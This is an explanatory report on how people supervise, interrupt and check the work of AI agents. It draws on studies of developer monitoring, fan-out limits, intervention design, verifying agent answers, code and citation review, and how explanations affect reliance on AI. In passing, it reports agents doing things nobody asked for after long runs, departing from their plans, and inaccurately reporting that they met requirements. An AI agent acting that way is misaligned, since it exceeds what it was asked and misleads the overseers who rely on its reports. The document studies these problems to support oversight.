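| Co-planning | Drafted plans with the agent, split up large tasks, and sometimes wrote the most important code themselves | They could not tell how much detail the agent needed |
| Real-time monitoring | Glanced at the agent's log and stated reasons, and sometimes stopped it | The stated reasons could be confidently wrong, and corrections often failed |
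| Review afterwards | Read the changed code and ran tests | They had not written the code, and had to review it again after every fix |

The developers rarely monitored running agents, and most never actively read an agent's reasoning. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly and were easy to review afterwards. Some noticed trouble indirectly, when a run took unusually long or a conversation went on for many turns. One found that after 30 minutes to an hour, an agent began doing things he had not asked for.

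When they reviewed finished work, the developers relied on four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. In the experiment by He and colleagues, however, agents often departed from a correct plan for a trip.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. The defects that Dissanayake and colleagues planted passed all the supplied tests.
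- They skimmed the code and the agent's summaries for anything odd, which can miss a subtle error in a plausible passage.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that they "looked legit".

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary when there is more output than anyone can check. They are most dangerous in combination. For example, a developer who skims code in an unfamiliar language because its tests passed has no independent evidence that the tests cover what matters.

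Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same large technology company, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025. People who give today's agents longer tasks may have more reason to monitor them and may find it harder to review everything at the end.

### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers far more people but cannot show what they were thinking. It examined how users of Claude Code supervised the agent as they gained experience. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving any actions in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share rose to more than 40 percent.

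Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. Anthropic defined a *turn* as lasting from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted about 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9 percent. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action, which leaves new users little need to interrupt, to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

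This is plausible, but the figures have other possible explanations. Experienced users may give Claude harder tasks, which need more correction. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have supervised differently from the start. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the increase in automatic approval may come from people learning to change the settings. The interruption rate also does not show whether users stopped Claude at the right moments or how many errors they missed.

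The reasons for interrupting suggest that many interruptions were not meant to prevent a failure. Claude classified 32 percent of them as supplying missing technical context or corrections. In 17 percent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 14 percent, users already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Interrupting because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much matches what developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues, since a person can notice that an agent is taking too long without reading anything it writes.

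Turn length also helps explain why experienced users might interrupt more while seldom watching closely. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, too short for a vigilance decrement. Few people would read a log attentively throughout the longest one in a thousand turns, which lasted more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes about three months before.

Anthropic found that at companies that build their own agents on its models, people appeared to be involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Anthropic concludes that rules should focus on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene effectively, rather than require a person to approve every action. Anthropic sells the agent and benefits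 from such rules, but the results of its test with dangerous commands also support not requiring approval for every action.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Many people now run several agents at once. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich of Brigham Young University describe a way, originally for robots, to estimate how many one person can handle. They call this number the *fan-out*. It depends on *neglect time*, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the person turns away, and *interaction time*, which is how long the person then needs to get it working well again.

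One robot takes up a share of the person's time equal to the interaction time divided by the sum of both times. The fan-out is 1 divided by that share:

Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose an agent runs for 20 minutes unattended and then needs 5 minutes of attention. It takes up a fifth of the person's time (5 of every 25 minutes), so the person can supervise 20 ÷ 5 + 1 = 5 agents, a number called the fan-out. If each agent needs 10 minutes of attention, the fan-out falls to 20 ÷ 10 + 1 = 3. To get back to 5, the designer could make the agents run for 40 minutes unattended or improve the interface so each visit takes 5 minutes again.

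Five is an upper limit because it leaves the person no free time and assumes that only one agent needs attention at a time. If two stop at once, one has to wait. The person also needs time to remember what each agent was doing. If this adds 2 minutes to each visit, the fan-out is 20 ÷ 7 + 1, or about 3.9, so in practice the person can manage three agents. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), expect these delays to grow with the number of robots, since the person has more robots to check and more situations to recall.

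Missed errors can lower the fan-out further. Olsen and Goodrich note that a robot may be moving quickly toward its target while heading into a dead end. An agent that takes a wrong turn after 8 minutes may likewise keep working until the 20th, producing results that someone has to throw away. Its neglect time is then 8 minutes, not 20, and the fan-out is 8 ÷ 5 + 1 = 2.6, or two agents. How long an agent runs before it needs correcting is much harder to measure than how long it runs before it stops.

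Olsen and Wood tested a version of the formula with simulated robots that searched mazes for targets. Eight people competed for cash prizes, each with 18 robots available. On average, each person kept 1.5 robots moving when the robots stopped at every obstacle, and 5.1 when the robots could plan a route around nearby obstacles. In another contest, a lower screen resolution forced people to scroll around the maze, and the average for the route-planning robots fell to 4.0. The robots were equally capable, so the worse display probably made each one harder to supervise.

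People also redirected robots earlier than the researchers had predicted from the robots' abilities, because they saw trouble coming or did not trust the robots to handle it. Neglect time therefore depends partly on the user. The formula gives a higher number of agents for someone who trusts them too much, even though that person misses more of their mistakes.

### Pausing, redirecting, taking over and going back

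A person who notices a problem can pause the agent, redirect it, or take over, and each of these needs support from the software. To pause the agent safely, the software has to stop it at a point where it will not leave a payment or a file half finished. To redirect it, the person needs to know which instruction or assumption caused the problem, and the new instruction has to replace the old one. To take over, the person needs access to the same files and web pages, and the software has to update the agent on any changes they made before it continues.

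Some of the developers interviewed could not reliably redirect an agent. One reported that giving an agent the right context partway through did not get it back on track, so he had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Starting again wastes any good work the agent has done. If the system saves the agent's work and instructions after each major step, the user can resume from the last good step. But restoring a saved step does not recall an email or refund a ticket, so the interface should list any outside effects that remain.

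*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2025) proposes designing for such interventions from the start. It defines an intervention as a temporary change to an automated process, after which the automation resumes. A system has *intervenability* if its interface lets people see and do what a successful intervention requires.

Herrmann uses automatic braking in trucks to show how an intervention button differs from an emergency stop. Some drivers switch the system off to prevent unwanted braking when cars merge closely in front of them, then forget to switch it back on. An intervention button would suspend the system for a set time and signal when it was active again.

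An intervention also differs from a reconfiguration, which changes the settings permanently. Telling a travel agent to avoid one airline during a strike is an intervention, while removing the airline from every future search is a reconfiguration. Herrmann recommends considering a permanent change if users keep making the same intervention.

He sorts interventions into six levels by the mental effort they take. The easiest is to pause the system or reject its decision until the situation changes. Harder ones include taking detailed control, changing a rule for the current case, and trying out a change to see what it does. The hardest are changes that apply in the future or affect several connected processes, because the person has to predict their effects.

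His requirements for the interface, applied here to an agent that books business trips, are as follows:

- Users can see what they need to decide whether to intervene, and what the intervention will do. For example, pausing might let a reserved fare expire.
- Everyone affected can see when an intervention begins and ends, and who is in control. A colleague should not assume that a paused agent is still booking the hotel.
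- The controls are quick to reach and easy to use, even when the user is working in another program.
- Users can end an intervention quickly and undo its effects where necessary.
- The system records each intervention and its effects, and users can add their reasons, so that the organization can find recurring problems.
- Users can choose among suitable kinds of intervention, such as changing this booking or all bookings next week.
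- Users can correct the part that failed. If the agent read an outdated timetable, they can replace the timetable without taking over the whole booking.

Herrmann derived these requirements from design principles and examples, and acknowledges that no empirical study has established them. He knows of no complete interface that meets them. He says experiments are difficult because people intervene in rare situations that researchers cannot easily reproduce. An organization can still test part of such a design by planting a fault in a practice run and timing how long users take to notice it, stop the agent and get it working correctly again.

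## Checking a finished result

Often a person gives the agent a task, does something else, and comes back to an answer and a trace of the agent's steps. They can check the outcome, for example by comparing a price with the one on the seller's website, or check the process by reading the trace.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied this kind of checking in three experiments, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The experiments used Magentic-UI, the web-browsing agent that lets users edit its plan before it starts.

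### A question with hidden assumptions

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time, so they had to leave each one and return to it. One task asked how much a family with two adults and children aged 5 and 2 would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets if they went four times a year. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong, even though the researchers accepted the agent's default choices unless the participant had asked for something else.

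The calculation itself is simple. If *A* is the price of an adult's daily ticket, *F* and *T* are the prices for the five-year-old and the two-year-old, and *P* is the cost of the passes, then:

Saving = 4 × (2*A* + *F* + *T*) − *P* = 8*A* + 4*F* + 4*T* − *P*

The difficulty lies in choosing the prices, which depend on things the question does not mention.

| Hidden question | What happened | Who noticed |
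|---|---|---|
| What does a child's ticket cost? | In six attempts, the agent could not find the price and estimated it | Three participants, none of whom then got the right answer |
| On which days will the family go? | Prices varied by day | Three participants, who wanted to use the average, the highest and the weekend price |
| Does the family live in Washington State? | The agent assumed that it did not | Two participants, one because the agent asked and one who happened to be watching |
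| Is the source official? | In one attempt, the agent was not on the aquarium's own website | The participant, who decided to trust it anyway |

The formula shows which of these to check first. A $5 error in the five-year-old's ticket price changes the answer by $20, while the same error in the adult price changes it by $40. A resident's discount or a cheaper day could change several prices at once.

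The agent's assumptions also depended little on the family. On the aquarium's website, residents have to tick a box to get the resident price, and the agent consistently assumed that the user was not a resident. On the Seattle Children's Museum's website, which lists all prices on one page, the agent consistently assumed that the user lived in Washington.

### Showing the process or the outcome

The second study compared three ways of summarizing a trace. Participants saw finished answers and had to decide whether each one was correct. Eight of the participants had also taken part in the first study.

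- The **flowchart** showed the agent's main actions in order.
- The **citation display** described the answer and how the agent had reached it, with links from phrases in the text to screenshots.
- The **specification** listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, with a check mark beside those the agent had met, and the assumptions it had made.

For the aquarium question, one requirement would be that the ticket total covers four visits, and one assumption would be that the family lives outside Washington.

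| Display | Wrong answers recognized | Right answers recognized | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39 percent | 92 percent | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52 percent | 83 percent | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65 percent | 100 percent | 8.7 minutes |

The figures in the first column correspond to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgments. Each display had its own set of tasks, so the flowchart may have done worse partly because its errors were harder to find. Participants opened the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. Some of the specification's advantage may come from the extra time people spent reading the trace themselves.

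Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". But an agent can take sensible steps, such as opening the aquarium's website, looking up the prices and subtracting one total from another, and still get the wrong answer because it used the wrong price.

Suppose that 70 percent of an agent's answers are right, and that its steps look sensible for 95 percent of the right answers and 90 percent of the wrong ones. Seeing sensible steps then raises the probability that an answer is right from 70 percent to only 71 percent. Now suppose the reviewer instead checks the agent's ticket price against the official page, and the two match for 95 percent of the right answers and 20 percent of the wrong ones. A match raises the probability from 70 percent to 92 percent.

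Reading the process can still reveal a missing step. One participant saw from the flow of decisions that the agent had skipped a required check of whether a reviewer had a child. Several people found the specification confusing because it separated the facts from the order in which the agent had found them.

### Showing what the agent did not find

A trace normally records what an agent did, but many errors come from something it failed to do. Another task in the first study was to list all the tuna appetizers on a cooking website. Five of ten attempts were wrong, usually because the agent had not scrolled down to the appetizer section, although the section's heading was visible. Someone who checked each recipe on such a list would find nothing wrong. To discover that the list was incomplete, they would need to compare it with something else, such as the website's own index.

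A missing price is easier to reveal. A line such as "Child's ticket: price not found, $20 estimated" would have alerted all six people whose agent guessed. One participant in the second study ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent could not find, while the other two displays suggested unjustified confidence.

For their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore gave each requirement one of three marks: a green check if the agent had met it, a red cross if the evidence contradicted it, and a yellow question mark if the agent had not found enough information. The last two marks distinguish a reason to reject the answer from a reason to look something up.

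### Faster checking, but no more errors caught

The third study combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could use a web browser and had about five minutes for each answer.

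They made 35 correct judgments out of 48 (73 percent) with the ordinary trace and 37 out of 48 (77 percent) with the new interface. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. They wrongly rejected two right answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface, which accounts for the difference.

When participants did catch an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary trace. The 41-second difference is about two-thirds of the typical spread of the times, which gives a Hedges' *g* of −0.65 after a correction for small samples. This is a medium effect, and the minus sign means the new interface was faster. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the true effect could be anything from a very large speedup to a slight slowdown. For accuracy, *g* was 0.18, with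 an interval from −0.52 to 0.94, so the study is too small to rule out a real improvement or a decline.

More worryingly, participants were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted when they used the new interface. Their average confidence in these answers was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary trace. This is a large effect (*g* = 0.85), though its interval runs from about 0 to 1.88. Their average confidence in the right answers they accepted was 4.7 with the new interface and 5.0 with the ordinary trace. With the ordinary trace, a second reviewer could therefore use low confidence to decide which accepted answers to recheck. This would not work with the new interface, because participants were about equally confident in the right and wrong answers they accepted.

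The check marks may be partly responsible. The researchers wrote the requirements, assumptions and highlights by hand, based on the agent's account of its work. If the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the interface showed a green check. A commercial product would have to generate all this automatically, which could add more mistakes. Testing each requirement against the website would also be safer than testing it against the agent's description.

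### When a check is worth its cost

Nobody can check everything this carefully. A check pays for itself, on average, when:

chance of an error × chance of catching it × loss from the error > cost of the check

Suppose 5 percent of an agent's results are wrong and a reviewer catches half of the errors, roughly the rate in the third study. A four-minute check by someone whose time costs $60 an hour costs $4. If an error would cost $600, the check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × $600 = $15, but if an error would cost $100, it saves only $2.50, less than the check costs. The check breaks even when an error would cost $160.

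A better display can make more checks worthwhile. If it raised the reviewer's chance of catching an error to 80 percent, the break-even loss would fall to $100. If the reviewer catches only 10 percent of errors, a check saves an average of $3 even when an error would cost $600, which is less than the check costs.

The same rule helps to choose between a quick check and a thorough one. Suppose the quick check costs $4 and catches 50 percent of errors, while the thorough one costs $12 and catches 90 percent. If 5 percent of results contain an error, the thorough check catches an error that the quick one would miss in 2 percent of results (0.05 × 0.4). The extra $8 is worth spending only if a missed error would cost more than $400 ($8 ÷ 0.02).

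People already make rough judgments about how much to check. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, who said they checked less when little was at stake, when they were in a hurry, or when the AI had been doing well. The last reason is weaker than it seems, because a short run of good results does not rule out occasional errors.

Results are much harder to check in some fields than in others. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how AI agents have made scientific ideas easy to produce, while testing them still requires laboratories, equipment and time for cells to grow. Mathematics is an exception, because a computer can easily check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean and will almost certainly catch any error in it. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the theorem they wanted to prove.

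### Reviewing AI-written code

Tests are the easiest way to check a computer program, and coding agents often write and run their own. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents added features to a program in stages, and researchers checked each stage with tests the agents could not see. When the agent's own tests passed at the end of a stage, the stage passed the hidden tests only 52.7 percent of the time. After a failed stage, this rate fell to 24.5 percent because agents rarely noticed their earlier mistakes.

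A reviewer can learn more from a test by first running it on the code from before the change. If the test already passes there, it cannot show that the change works. The agents ran this check in only 23 of 321 cases.

People who read the code themselves do better when they stop and think. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who fixed a hidden defect spent 62 percent of the task without typing, compared with 43 percent for those who missed it. Programming skill also seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although the experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

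Some tasks in this experiment contained an obvious defect that made the supplied tests fail. When the task right after one of these contained a hidden defect, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code separated the two, they fixed the hidden defect in only 1 of 11 cases. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful only briefly.

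Telling reviewers that AI wrote code may not make them more careful. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code. People had written all of it, but some passages were labeled as AI-generated. Reviewers looked at the labeled passages for longer, up to 60 percent longer for more complex code, but their eyes moved across the code in equally large jumps, which suggests that they did not read it more thoroughly. The label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and fourteen reviewers used it, some as a requirement to check the code against. The researchers did not measure how many bugs the reviewers found.

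Much AI-written code gets no recorded review. Programmers usually propose a change to a shared program in a *pull request*, which others can comment on before accepting it. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents on the code-sharing site GitHub. About 61 percent had no recorded review. Of the rest, 59 percent had comments only from AI, 10 percent only from people, and 31 percent from both.

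A fairer comparison uses only projects that received pull requests from both people and agents. In those projects, people reviewed about 30 percent of the AI-written pull requests and 31 percent of the human-written ones. But 26 percent of people's comments on the AI-written pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix something, compared with 2 percent on the human-written ones. Counting comments therefore overstates how much people evaluated the agents' code. The records also don't show when someone read a change carefully and accepted it without comment.

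### Checking cited sources

A research agent's report usually comes with citations, but few readers open them. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) tested several AI chat systems and found that users clicked on or hovered over fewer than a quarter of the references in each. The rates were highest for ChatGPT, where users hovered over about 22 percent of references and clicked on about 12 percent. Users were highly satisfied even with systems whose references were less accurate.

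Some experts also take citations on trust. In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 39 of 94 researchers said they copied reference details into their papers without checking them, and 13 of 75 said they cited papers suggested by AI without reading them. Of 30 who reviewed other people's papers, 23 did not check the references thoroughly.

Citations can do harm when readers don't open them, because they make an answer look more reliable. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) summarizes research in which people were more confident in their answers when an AI system gave sources. Those who verified the sources got better at telling when to rely on the AI, though they still accepted some wrong answers. People often ignored links to other websites, but engaged more with evidence that opened beside the claim.

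Software can often confirm that a source exists. The reader still has to find the passage that supports the claim and judge whether the source is a good one. For the aquarium question, a ticket reseller's page might contain the exact price the agent cited and still be the wrong page to use. Even accurate citations do not show that the report answers the right question, as Wen and colleagues found when their research agents received incomplete requests.

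Citations also direct the reader to the sources the agent used. A participant in the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues complained that this made it hard to check an answer against other sources. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) partly addresses this with a display that opens groups of short excerpts when the reader clicks a claim. Supporting evidence appears in black and contradicting evidence in red, and the reader can go on to the works those excerpts cite. The display shows disagreement, but a reader who suspects the system has missed an important source still has to search independently.

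Checking a small random sample of citations will miss most individual errors, so it is usually better to start with the claims that would change the conclusion if they were false.

### AI reviewers

AI can also help with the checking. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes to public software projects, each of which had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. The best reviewer identified the bug in its first five comments 71.9 percent of the time, compared with 47.7 percent for a model from five months earlier. AI reviewers did worse on large changes, on bugs that depended on distant parts of the program, and on a company's private code. Some accepted a misleading description of the change as accurate, so letting a reviewer rely on the author's summary is risky. The test measured how many known bugs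 the reviewers found and did not count false alarms.

AI reviewers often miss the concerns that people raise about what a document should contain. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of files that give coding agents standing instructions. In 109 of 139 cases where a person and an AI had both reviewed the same AI-written file, the person raised a concern that the AI had missed. About 25 percent of people's comments were about something missing, compared with 5 percent of the AI's. In a separate test, three AI reviewers with access to the whole project reproduced only 1.3 to 3.9 percent of 1,912 concerns that people had raised.

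A reviewer can often tell from the code that a program has a bug, meaning that it fails to do what it is supposed to do. But whether a team needs another rule depends on what the team wants, which may not be written down anywhere.

AI reviewers also check material that people skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. Several were impressed that the AI had read the authors' code, and one said that a human reviewer would not have opened it to find the problem.

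An AI review may do little to help the person who reads it. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 developers review programs containing planted problems, with and without a review written by ChatGPT. With the AI's review, the developers found more minor problems but not more of the serious ones, and they mostly looked at the places the AI had pointed out. They saved no time, even when the researchers gave them a review that listed every planted problem, because they had to check each comment against the code. Today's AI reviewers find more bugs, but people may be just as likely to neglect the parts of a program the AI doesn't comment on.

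AI assistance can make people worse at catching the AI's mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks such as recognizing false statements and unsafe plans. Some worked alone, some saw up to three possible answers, with reasons, from an AI, and some worked through smaller questions that an AI had mostly answered. The researchers took the most common answer from three people in each group.

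| | Alone | With possible answers | With smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all items | 62.5 percent | 61.7 percent | 64.5 percent |
| Accuracy on items the AI got wrong | About 36 percent | 21 percent | 22 percent |

People did better on the items the AI got right, so overall accuracy hardly changed. An organization that looked only at overall accuracy would miss that its reviewers were now correcting far fewer of the AI's errors. Because of how the researchers assigned people to groups, the study does not prove that the assistance caused the difference.

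A controlled study at Google DeepMind suggests that an assistant should give people evidence and let them decide whether a claim is true. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check factual sentences about which an AI fact-checker was unsure. When the AI was right, people who saw only its search results and quotations from web pages were right 79 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for people without help. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 64 and 62 percent, so the assistance did not mislead them. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85 percent when the AI was right, but significantly lowered it when the AI was wrong.

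*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that people approve AI-written code because it looks correct and passes its tests, and that a second, independent agent should review it instead. A person would step in only if an agent was uncertain or the change was especially risky. This works only if agents tend to be uncertain when they are wrong.

One way to divide the checking is to have people decide only the cases on which the AI is least confident. In a study by Jain and colleagues, the AI alone was right on 87.7 percent of 1,918 sentences. Accuracy rose to 89.3 percent when people decided the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, and to 91.3 percent when those people also saw the AI's evidence. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and assistance, and even the best rule of this kind for each combination did slightly worse on average than using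 the people or the AI, whichever was more accurate. Under such a rule, people also never see the errors about which the AI is confident.

When Jain and colleagues repeated their test after the fact-checkers had gained practice, the fact-checkers' accuracy without help had risen from 75 to 83 percent. Search results and quotations no longer made them more accurate, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than when they worked alone.

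## Showing reasons and confidence

Designers often add reasons to an AI's recommendation, along with an estimate of how likely it is to be right. They expect both to help people accept good advice and reject bad advice. If an AI diagnoses pneumonia because of a shadow on an X-ray, a doctor can look at the shadow and reject the diagnosis if the shadow is only the edge of a rib. But such additions made the practiced fact-checkers in the study by Jain and colleagues less accurate, so designers can't assume they will help.

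### A fairer test of explanations

Early experiments seemed to show that explanations helped people make more accurate decisions with an AI. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these experiments was more accurate than the people. In one experiment, people guessing strangers' income brackets were right 65 percent of the time alone and 73 percent with an AI that explained its advice, but the AI alone was right 75 percent of the time. When an AI is usually right, anything that makes people agree with it more often raises their accuracy, even an explanation that tells them nothing useful.

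Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their studies involved 1,626 people, who judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Some worked alone. Others saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, with or without an explanation. The explanation highlighted influential words or phrases in the reviews, and gave a short argument written by an expert for the logic questions. The researchers paid a bonus for judging more than 90 percent of the reviews correctly. The AI was right 84 percent of the time, so nobody could earn the bonus by copying it.

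On the beer reviews, people scored 82 percent alone, 89 percent with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88 percent when highlighted words were added. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. For beer reviews and logic questions, the explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly canceled out.

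The book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people did about 5 percent better with highlighted words than without. Most of its mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed these mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less.

The researchers also tried showing reasons for the two most likely answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with its uncertain recommendations less often. That only helps if they can find a better answer, and their accuracy did not significantly improve.

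### Making a check cheaper than the task

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues replied in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that explanations can help if they make checking easy enough. They treat overreliance as partly a choice about effort. A person can accept the AI's answer, check its explanation or do the task themselves, and each option takes some effort.

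Suppose an AI is wrong in 20 percent of cases and each mistake costs a worker $5. Accepting every answer costs an average of $1 per case. Doing the task alone takes $2 worth of time, so accepting is cheaper. If an explanation lets the worker catch every mistake for $0.50 worth of time, checking becomes the cheapest option. If the explanation takes $1.50 worth of time to work through, accepting every answer is still cheapest.

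The researchers tested this idea in five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), overreliance depended on how hard the task was, how hard the explanation was to check, and how much money was at stake. Mazes suit this test because tracing a suggested path is much faster than finding one. The result supports using explanations that save effort, even without *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think before they can accept advice.

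The person checking an AI's advice may not be the one harmed if it is wrong, and may even prefer not to know the reasons behind it. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which people reviewed requests for $10,000 loans with advice from an AI. They often skipped an explanation that could have revealed whether race or gender had influenced the advice, especially when their bonuses depended on borrowers repaying the loans.

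### Whether the reader can verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps someone decide only as far as it lets them verify that the AI's answer is correct. An account of how the AI reached the answer may not help them do that. Fok and Weld also argue that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.

A travel agent program might recommend a flight because it lands at 10:40, before the traveler's meeting, and the traveler can check the arrival time and the calendar. If a program predicts that a student will fail a course because they study little, the student's record can show how much they study but not whether they will fail.

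Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested predictions of this second kind. They showed 320 people facts about individuals and asked whether each individual had passed a course or earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, and most also saw a written explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations did not significantly change accuracy, but they made people follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. This happened even though participants learned after every decision whether they had been right.

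A written explanation can work much better when the reader can see the evidence. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 university students ten LSAT logic questions each. The AI was right on six and wrong on four. The students saw its answer alone or with one of three additions.

| What students saw | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
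|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5 percent | 27.5 percent | 48.5 percent |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0 percent | 35.0 percent | 47.0 percent |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3 percent | 36.2 percent | 55.5 percent |
| Answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2 percent | 47.5 percent | 72.5 percent |

The language model's explanations improved both kinds of decision, and only the students who saw them did better than the AI's 60 percent. If an explanation points to a gap in an argument, the student can reread the argument to check. Even so, students failed to correct more than half of the AI's wrong answers.

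The same researchers found no such benefit for visual puzzles in which people choose the shape that completes a pattern. In one study, 27 people answered each puzzle three times. They were right 37.0 percent of the time on their own, 49.8 percent after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 percent after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

In a second puzzle study, people corrected 16.2 percent of the AI's errors when it gave written explanations and 37.5 percent when it gave probabilities. However, each group had only 20 people, and the differences among the groups fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. SmarterArticles reports that the study's first version was titled *The Persuasion Paradox* and included a warning that fluent explanations systematically increase reliance. The researchers removed the word "persuasion"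 when they revised the paper in August 2026.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations of visual patterns are harder to check because people have to translate the words back into shapes. Their two tasks used different AI models, so the type of task may not fully account for the results.

Explanations can also draw attention away from the evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked people's eyes as they used a prototype that suggested changes to nurses' shifts. Participants liked the explanations, but the explanations had no significant effect on how many suggestions they accepted or how confident they felt. When an explanation was on the screen, people looked less at the shift plan, which they needed to judge the suggestion.

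People who know the subject may find it easier to check an AI's answers. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) reports research on skin cancer diagnosis in which non-experts deferred to AI assistance even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors.

### Screening submissions to MIT Solve

In a field experiment, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested explanations on real work that involves a lot of judgment. For *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, they had 228 people screen 48 submissions to MIT Solve, which runs challenges that invite proposals for dealing with social problems. The screeners made 3,002 decisions in total. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 of the screeners were experts and 156 were not.

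*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by the consultancy Okoone, describes a study in which three groups decided whether to pass or reject submissions. One group worked without AI, a second saw a language model's recommendation for each submission, and a third saw the recommendation with a written rationale. The summary reports that both groups shown recommendations agreed with the AI roughly 75 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the group working without it, so most of the increase came from the recommendation itself rather than the rationale.

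Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that the AI's rationales made people especially likely to follow its advice to reject a submission. As a result, people rejected substantially more submissions that an expert panel would have advanced. People who saw rationales were also less likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong. The researchers think these people relied on the rationales instead of checking the submissions themselves.

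The 2025 paper reports that people made better decisions with AI recommendations than without AI, whether or not the recommendations included rationales, and that rationales brought no further improvement. The newer version, which Wright quotes, reports that only recommendations without rationales improved decisions. Neither version reports that adding rationales to recommendations led to better decisions.

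An earlier version, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), reports a result that fits Fok and Weld's argument. People followed recommendations with rationales 12 percentage points more often than those without when the criteria were subjective. Rationales made no difference for objective criteria, which people could check against the submission.

The experiment measured quality by agreement with four experts, so a "wrong" rejection is one they would not have made. Nobody yet knows which projects would have succeeded. The experts may also have shared some of the AI's preferences, which would make its advice look better than it was.

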